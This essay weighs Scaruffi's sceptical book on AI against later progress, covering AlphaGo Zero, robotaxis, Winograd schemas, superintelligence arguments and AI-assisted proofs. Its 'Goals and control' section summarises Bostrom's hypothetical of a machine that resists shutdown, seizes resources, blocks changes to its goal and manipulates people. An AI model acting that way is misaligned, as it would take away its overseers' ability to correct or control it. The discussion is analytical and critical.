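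Reinforcement learning fits the first half of Scaruffi's pattern better, since he traces it to the 1950s, but it doesn't need human examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a language model that it had rewarded mainly for correct answers, without worked solutions to copy. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 16% to 71%. It had already learned from human text, and people supplied the problems, but it found its own ways of solving them.

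### Learning without human games

DeepMind had already gone further with the game of go. In 2016 Scaruffi wrote that deep learning "depends in an essential way on human expertise", and AlphaGo did start by imitating human games (150,000 by his count, 100,000 according to Quanta Magazine (2017)). AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played random moves against itself. Before each move it searched ahead, using its network to judge which lines were promising. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which improved the next search. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that after three days it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

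Scaruffi had said he would be impressed by a machine that plays go well with limited knowledge of past games and a limited number of steps per move. He thought such a machine would need intuition and would probably wake up at night and write a poem. AlphaGo Zero had no knowledge of past human games. DeepMind also rated its network when it chose moves without searching ahead, and it was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. It had played millions of games against itself, far more than any person could, so Scaruffi might say that its knowledge was not limited. Still, it came close to his description without writing any poems.

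By the 2018 edition, Scaruffi admits that "so far we've been humbled by the machines". He responds that a human expert has to design the learner, and that go and Atari games are very simple environments. In Smithsonian magazine, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson also disputes that AlphaZero started as a blank slate. Scaruffi was right at the time that machines were not "(yet) designers of learning agents". But in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered a learning rule that outperformed human-designed ones on Atari games.

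The simplicity of go is a stronger objection. A commentator in AIwire (2017) also raised it, arguing that go is "highly structured data in a clearly defined environment" while images and speech are not. DeepMind (2017) hoped to apply similar techniques to other structured problems such as protein folding. It later succeeded with proteins, but AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over five decades, the kind of dataset Scaruffi had in mind.

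The rules of go determine who won, so a program can find out whether its own move was good. The same is true of a mathematics problem with a known answer, but translation has no such rules. Scaruffi warned that Google's translation software would never improve by learning from its own mediocre translations, which were starting to fill the web. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues confirmed the danger in *Nature* in 2024, when they trained language models on the output of earlier models and the text degenerated within a few generations. Other researchers have found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

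### Structured environments

Scaruffi's argument about surroundings is more original, and he illustrates it with his own travels. In some poor countries, he writes, a passenger doesn't know when the bus will come, what it will look like or what the fare will be. In a rich country the bus has a number, a timetable and a marked stop, a machine sells the ticket, and a screen shows where to get off, so a robot could use it far more easily. At the airport of a Western capital, he once had to show his passport, boarding pass and earlier receipts to change three dollars, a transaction a robot could have handled. On the border between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, he had to pick an honest money changer out of a mob, bargain over the rate, check the notes and watch for pickpockets.

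A company writes rules for a job so that cheaper, less skilled people can do it. The rules remove ambiguity, which people handle well and machines badly, and leave a series of steps that a machine can follow. Scaruffi's example is a sandwich chain, where fixed questions and a fixed procedure let a teenager do the work of a chef. He says a robot will replace the teenager as soon as it is cheaper.

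A lot of automation has worked like this. Amazon's first warehouse robots, for example, navigated by floor markers in areas closed to people. But language models have started to handle input that people used to have to organize for machines. Scaruffi wrote that callers can't simply explain their problem to an automatic phone system, and that machines could do very little in health care until people had put doctors' messy notes into databases. Callers can now explain their problem, and software can turn a conversation between doctor and patient into notes. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, more than 7,000 doctors used such software for 2.5 million visits in a little over a year. It saved them nearly 16,000 hours, or about 22 seconds a visit.

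### Robotaxis and household robots

Driving is the hardest case for Scaruffi's argument. He wrote that whoever says a computer is driving a car is "distorting the facts", because the orderly roads guide the car as rails guide a locomotive. He argued that a computer could not cope with driving in Tehran or Lagos. He predicted that people would have to equip roads to give driverless cars constant instructions before the cars could use ordinary streets.

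Driverless taxis now run on ordinary city streets. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years later than Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had promised such cars. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu runs driverless taxis in Wuhan, a Chinese city of over 13 million people. Scaruffi warned that anyone who fell asleep in a self-driving car would be far more likely to die, but by Waymo's own comparison, its cars have about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same places.

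But Scaruffi was right about the maps. Waymo maps each city in detail before carrying passengers there, and neither company has tried to operate in Tehran or Lagos. People also still do some of the work that he said a real driver must do. Depot staff plug the cars in, and in Atlanta Waymo has paid delivery workers to shut doors that passengers left open, because the car cannot leave with a door open.

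A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 came close to a controlled test of Scaruffi's theory, since it removed only part of the structure. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe, and these piled up. Human drivers mostly managed without the lights, so the cars needed more structure than people do, though less than Scaruffi claimed.

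Robots have done much worse in homes, which have no lanes or traffic lights. Scaruffi points out that 47 years after the first car, Americans owned 25 million of them, while 47 years after Shakey, the first mobile general-purpose robot, he could find no robots in the street. Delivery robots now travel on pavements in some cities, but general-purpose household robots are still rare. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern tried one. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

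Autonomous robots can do some housework in laboratories and trial homes. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. With training data from about 100 homes, they did almost as well as robots trained in the test homes. This is evidence that a robot can learn to deal with disorder, although these robots were slow and made many mistakes.

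### Scaruffi's own tests

The book proposes several tests of real intelligence, and machines have passed some of them. In one test, the examiner says that a doll will not fit in a box because it is too big, and asks which is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the doll to the box, so grammar alone doesn't determine it. Scaruffi expected people to answer correctly almost every time and machines to be right half the time, by guessing. Two such questions would probably be enough to identify the machine, since a guesser gets both right only one time in four.

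The question is a Winograd schema, a type of puzzle that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right. By 2019 language models were above 90% on the standard set, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a larger and harder one, where people get about 94%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reviewed the results in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) and concluded that the programs had beaten the test without showing the general common sense that Levesque had hoped it would require.

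Another test is to translate "'Thou' is an Old English word" into Italian. In 2016 a program might turn "Thou" into "Tu", which makes the sentence false because "tu" is not an English word. Today's chatbots leave "Thou" unchanged. Scaruffi foresaw that an engineer might patch this one sentence, so his other examples are more useful. Ronald Reagan joked that the nine most terrifying words in English are "I'm from the government and I'm here to help". Scaruffi's Italian version has ten words, so he wants the translator to change the number. An even better translator would drop the pronoun "io", as Italians usually do, and keep the count at nine.

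His hardest example is Bertrand Russell's paradox of the smallest positive integer that "cannot be described in fewer than fifteen words", a description of fourteen words. The Italian translation has sixteen, so "fifteen" must become "seventeen" to preserve the paradox. A program has to count the words in its translation to make this change, and chatbots were notoriously bad at counting until they began to reason step by step before answering. Machine translation has improved enormously since 2016, but it isn't perfect. Language models took most of the top places in 2024 at WMT, the main annual translation contest, and the organizers still subtitled their report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

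Scaruffi named a test after himself in which a robot and a person are given a soccer ball to see who dribbles better. A robot that outdid Lionel Messi would impress him, but none is close. In 2024 DeepMind reported that small humanoids had learned on their own to play one-on-one soccer, first in simulation, and walked almost three times as fast as with hand-written instructions. When university teams of humanoids played three-a-side in Beijing in June 2025, the final ended 5–3 and helpers carried two of the robots off on stretchers. RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, aims for robots to beat the human world champions by 2050, 1,400 years before Scaruffi's date for decent play.

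Even a robot that won at soccer might not satisfy Scaruffi. He imagines friends in AI laboratories designing one that intercepts every ball and shoots too hard and too accurately for any goalkeeper, but he rejects it in advance because clocks and photocopiers also do things that people cannot. He says Messi's dribbling is different but doesn't explain how someone judging the robot could tell.

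## Can machines become more intelligent than humans, and when?

Scaruffi thinks that machines as intelligent as humans are possible, and that only the date is in doubt. He tentatively concludes that machines more intelligent than humans are not possible, but admits that this depends on "a very vague definition" of intelligence. In the postscript, however, he denies having argued that superhuman intelligence is impossible, and adds that it is already all around us. The two passages agree only if "superhuman" changes its meaning from a mind that is better overall to a single skill that people lack.

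### Bats, clocks and ladders

Scaruffi's fourth reason for not fearing AI is that animals already outdo humans at single skills. Bats catch insects in total darkness, and purple martins fly from Brazil to the United States and back without maps. Ant colonies used something like the internet's traffic control for about 100 million years before engineers thought of it. Scaruffi suspects that people will call a skill superhuman only when a machine has it. In 2018 he added the example of the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. He says a ten-line program on a 1941 computer could write all of it without any AI.

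A machine could start producing the books in Borges's library, but the number of books has more than 1.8 million digits, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Intelligence is needed to find the one that contains a proof or a cure. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also excludes bats and clocks, because it requires a machine to far outdo people in virtually all areas of thought.

A better objection is that intelligence has no single scale. Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject a single scale and expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. That describes today's systems well. But an athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is better than the others under any scoring system, and a machine could likewise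 surpass people in every mental ability.

Scaruffi asks for a list of the tasks that AGI must do, and wonders whether it includes riding a bus in Zambia. Without a list, he writes, predicting AGI is as scientific as predicting the coming of Jesus. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, suggested a test that requires a machine to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations in US government statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost.

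Scaruffi also compares AI progress to building taller and taller ladders, which makes virtually no progress towards flying, and he doubts that ladders will turn into birds. The comparison holds only if going beyond human intelligence takes a different technology from reaching it. That wasn't the case in Go, where AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to playing better than any human with one training method, and nothing special happened when it reached the human level.

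There are physical reasons to doubt that human brains are near the upper limit of intelligence. According to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second at most, about four million times slower than signals can travel in a machine, though faster signals don't guarantee faster thought. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* discusses whether brains made of neurons are approaching a hard limit, but a limit on neurons would not apply to chips.

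### Understanding everything in the end

Scaruffi argues that nothing could be more intelligent than people, drawing on two thinkers who disagree with each other. McGinn believes in "cognitive closure", the idea that every kind of mind has limits to what it can know. If so, some minds could have wider limits than ours. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that follows universal laws.

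Scaruffi suspects that consciousness may be beyond human understanding, but thinks that humans will eventually understand whatever formulas can express. He argues that if formulas can express everything in nature, people will eventually understand everything, and "we are the highest form of intelligence that can possibly exist". On this view, a machine too intelligent for us to understand would have to break the laws of nature, so it would not be a machine.

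But if consciousness really is beyond us, a better mind would have at least one thing left to understand. The argument also relies too heavily on the word "eventually". Most mathematics students eventually understand calculus, but this doesn't make them the equals of Newton and Leibniz, who discovered it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Deutsch's view, if correct, might rule out quality superintelligence, but not the other two. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a brain would do a century of thinking in less than four days, and people could eventually understand its results.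 Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) also reports Deutsch's view that AGI must be possible.

Scaruffi concedes much of this elsewhere. He imagines an AI that learns in a few seconds everything that every other AI knows. In a later chapter, he writes that speed "creates the 'superhuman' intelligence", which he considers vastly inferior to ours but very fast at computing. That is close to a speed superintelligence. Collective superintelligence may already exist. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding gives the chipmaker Intel as an example, because its teams of engineers use software that calculates what no person could. Vinding adds that this has produced continued growth, but hardly an abrupt explosion.

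Scaruffi also finds it "a bit of an oxymoron" that a lower intelligence could intentionally build a higher one, though he accepts that it could happen by luck. The mathematician John von Neumann thought otherwise. In a passage that appears in the Foresight Institute's *singularity part 5*, he describes a critical level of complexity above which machines can build machines more complex than themselves. Training a neural network falls somewhere between intention and luck. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, did not choose its moves, and none of them could have beaten Lee Sedol.

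### The halting problem

Scaruffi next argues from mathematics that there is a limit to what machines can "understand", no matter how much progress they make. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. If one could, somebody could use it to write a program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs.

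The halting theorem does set a limit on machines, but people have no method that works for every program either. Scaruffi also mistakenly describes the undecidable program as one that "will never halt". Anyone can see that a program that repeats a single instruction forever never halts. The theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether programs halt, but it doesn't rule out deciding individual cases.

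For example, a program can check whole numbers one by one for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. For 167 years nobody knew whether that program would ever stop. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI proved the hypothesis, which means the program will never stop. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

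The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, whom Scaruffi cites, used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that people can do something machines can't. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved, and a person can see that the sentence is true. But the person has to assume that the axioms are consistent, and a machine that makes the same assumption can prove the sentence too. Scaruffi isn't fully persuaded by the argument, and notes that nobody has spelled out what such machines will never do better than us.

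These theorems do have consequences for mathematics. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) uses results of this kind to argue that discovering proofs is inherently difficult. But it is difficult for human mathematicians too, and they still find proofs. *AI Mathematician* (He, 2026) quotes a colleague's remark that the practising mathematician "hardly ever worries about Gödel".

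### From 200,000 years to never

Scaruffi forecasts when a machine will be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense and social skills, a definition he takes from a 2011 survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. He expects such a machine in roughly 200,000 years, the time he thinks evolution takes to produce a new species at least as intelligent as ours. He also asks when engineers, working in incremental steps from the machines of 2016, will build one that can hold a conversation like his with the reader, and he answers "Never". He left both estimates unchanged in 2018.

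Scaruffi gets "never" by projecting the progress he had seen in AI, "very little and very slow", which he says gives an infinite time. Only a complete lack of progress would make the time infinite. At a metre a day, a walker would still cross a 4,000-kilometre continent in about 11,000 years. Scaruffi's figure of 200,000 years is no better supported, because he insists in another chapter that machines do not evolve and that people improve them.

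Scaruffi was far bolder about biotechnology. He thought it was truly accelerating, so it could create an artificial intelligence within a year and a superhuman one within a decade. The decade has now passed without a superhuman one. His forecast is also hard to reconcile with the argument he uses from Deutsch that nothing can be more intelligent than people, which would rule out a superhuman organism too.

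Many leading AI researchers doubted at the time that superintelligence was near. In March 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, 80 fellows answered: a quarter said superintelligence would never come, two-thirds said it would take more than 25 years, and nobody expected it within ten.

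Scaruffi was also pessimistic because he believed that cheap computing power holds AI back. Besides Watt's engine, he cites Edwin Drake, who struck oil in Pennsylvania when whale oil for lamps was running short, and the Romans, who had water power and knew how to use it but never started an industrial revolution because they had slaves. He may be right that abundance weakened the motive for studying how minds work, but his forecast of what machines would be able to do was wrong.

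### Conversation and proof

The book's prediction of "never" held for about six years, until ChatGPT. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a human character, 73% of the time.

Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) examines the dispute over whether language models have passed Turing's test and what passing would prove. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) accepts that by many measures they have passed, but questions whether this makes them intelligent. Scaruffi's forecast was about carrying on a conversation, so it fails whether or not the models are intelligent.

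Scaruffi predicted that the next advance would come from a new dataset, so he would contradict himself if he replied that the transformer was a breakthrough and not an incremental step. He also thought a machine that could read a novel might take 50 or 100 years, but chatbots now summarize and discuss novels.

AI's work in mathematics is even harder to reconcile with the book. Scaruffi wrote that machines do their job "with absolutely no imagination" and asked when one had last surprised anybody. In a 2018 chapter, he asked how a program could simulate the intuition and ingenuity that Turing thought mathematics required. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard,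 so almost certainly no fast program can do it. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The mathematician, Levent Alpöge, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof that Lean's community certified has 17 million lines, which would take about 140 years to read at a line a minute during working hours. A later version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), would take about eight months.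 People had not found a proof in 167 years, but they can at least read this one eventually and perhaps understand it, as Deutsch would expect.

These results refute Scaruffi's claims about conversation and imagination, and his method of extrapolation. They don't quite refute his 200,000-year figure, because people still set the priorities in AI research and no machine can yet take over virtually all cognitive tasks from them. Still, scientific creativity was on Sandberg and Bostrom's list, and Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said he had been "completely blown away in the past year" (Grove, 2026, *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*).

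Other claims depend on definitions, so no result could refute them. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo at go, but Scaruffi writes that the program did not "win" because it had no idea it was playing. He would also hesitate to call a machine superhuman if it was less conscious than he is. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the related argument that the known mechanism of language models explains their behaviour without assuming that they understand anything. Scaruffi is in a poor position to agree, since another of his chapters describes people as machines too, guided by genes, upbringing and events.

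### The singularity as a religion

Scaruffi suspects that the singularity meets a religious need. He says its believers are building a god that optimists expect to make everyone immortal and pessimists expect to kill everyone. He has not met anyone who expects, as religions usually teach, that good people will go to paradise and bad people to hell. He takes the closest parallels from Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian writers on the end of the world. Both groups despise the decaying body and look forward to eternal life and unlimited knowledge.

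The comparison with religion may explain why people like the idea of a singularity, but why people believe something doesn't settle whether it is true. Scaruffi himself warns at length that climate change and dwindling resources could bring back "the ages of starvation". He believes this because he trusts the science, and it would be silly to dismiss his warning because it sounds like the Book of Revelation. To his credit, he also suspects a kind of religion among the sceptics, who may not want to hear that human intelligence is nothing special.

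Kelly is more careful in comparing belief in a superhuman takeover to religion. On The Technium, he first argues that the assumptions behind such a takeover have no evidence. Scaruffi's claim that the singularity isn't a scientific topic needs similar care, because he also claims that it is very unlikely. Haggstrom (2013), answering another critic, points out that these are separate claims and that neither immediately implies the other.

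### Goals and control

Bostrom argues that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, even a pointless one. Almost any goal would also give it reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and stop people from changing the goal. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips turns the whole planet into them. His warning doesn't depend on immortality or on a particular date. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* sums up the fear as a machine that manipulates people or uses their bodies as raw material.

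Scaruffi hardly engages with any of this. He mentions Bostrom's organizations, the 2011 survey and a remark about AI's receding arrival date, but never names Bostrom in the closing chapters. There he cites warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and replies that nobody is even remotely close to building truly intelligent machines. In 2018 he added that a machine with great ideas would excite him, as intelligent people do. That assumes the machine would be benign, which Bostrom doubts.

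A few passages come close to the problem by accident. Scaruffi worries about trading programs too fast for people to supervise, and suggests speed limits enforced by faster "cop" programs, but he doesn't ask who would control those programs. He imagines machines that multiply and use up the Earth's resources within a few years, but treats this as a problem of economic growth. He also complains about a university whose computers cool the buildings on chilly evenings. People bring winter coats, and after months of asking he still hadn't found anyone who could stop it. He presents this as an example of stupid machines, but it is also an example of a machine with the wrong goal that people can't correct, even though it doesn't resist.

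Scaruffi would not panic even if the singularity came, because bacteria survived the arrival of more complex life. Bostrom instead compares humans to gorillas, whose future now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

### Losing skills

Scaruffi's greatest fear is "the first major regression in intelligence in the history of our species". He writes that machines can pass the Turing test by getting smarter, or people can help them by getting dumber. Whenever a machine takes over a skill, people practice it less and eventually lose it. Someone who always follows a navigator, for example, never learns to form a mental map. In his postscript, Scaruffi blames rules and regulations instead of technology, but in the chapter he blames both, along with shorter attention spans.

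Some evidence comes from a study of doctors by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies, and looked only at examinations done without AI. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. However, this was not a randomized trial, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier.

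Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without it. The group with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assistant did not make the work significantly faster. The trial measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost an old one, and because the test came straight after the lesson, the results don't show how long the gap lasts. In the AI group, those who handed the work over to the assistant typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits, so the people who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.
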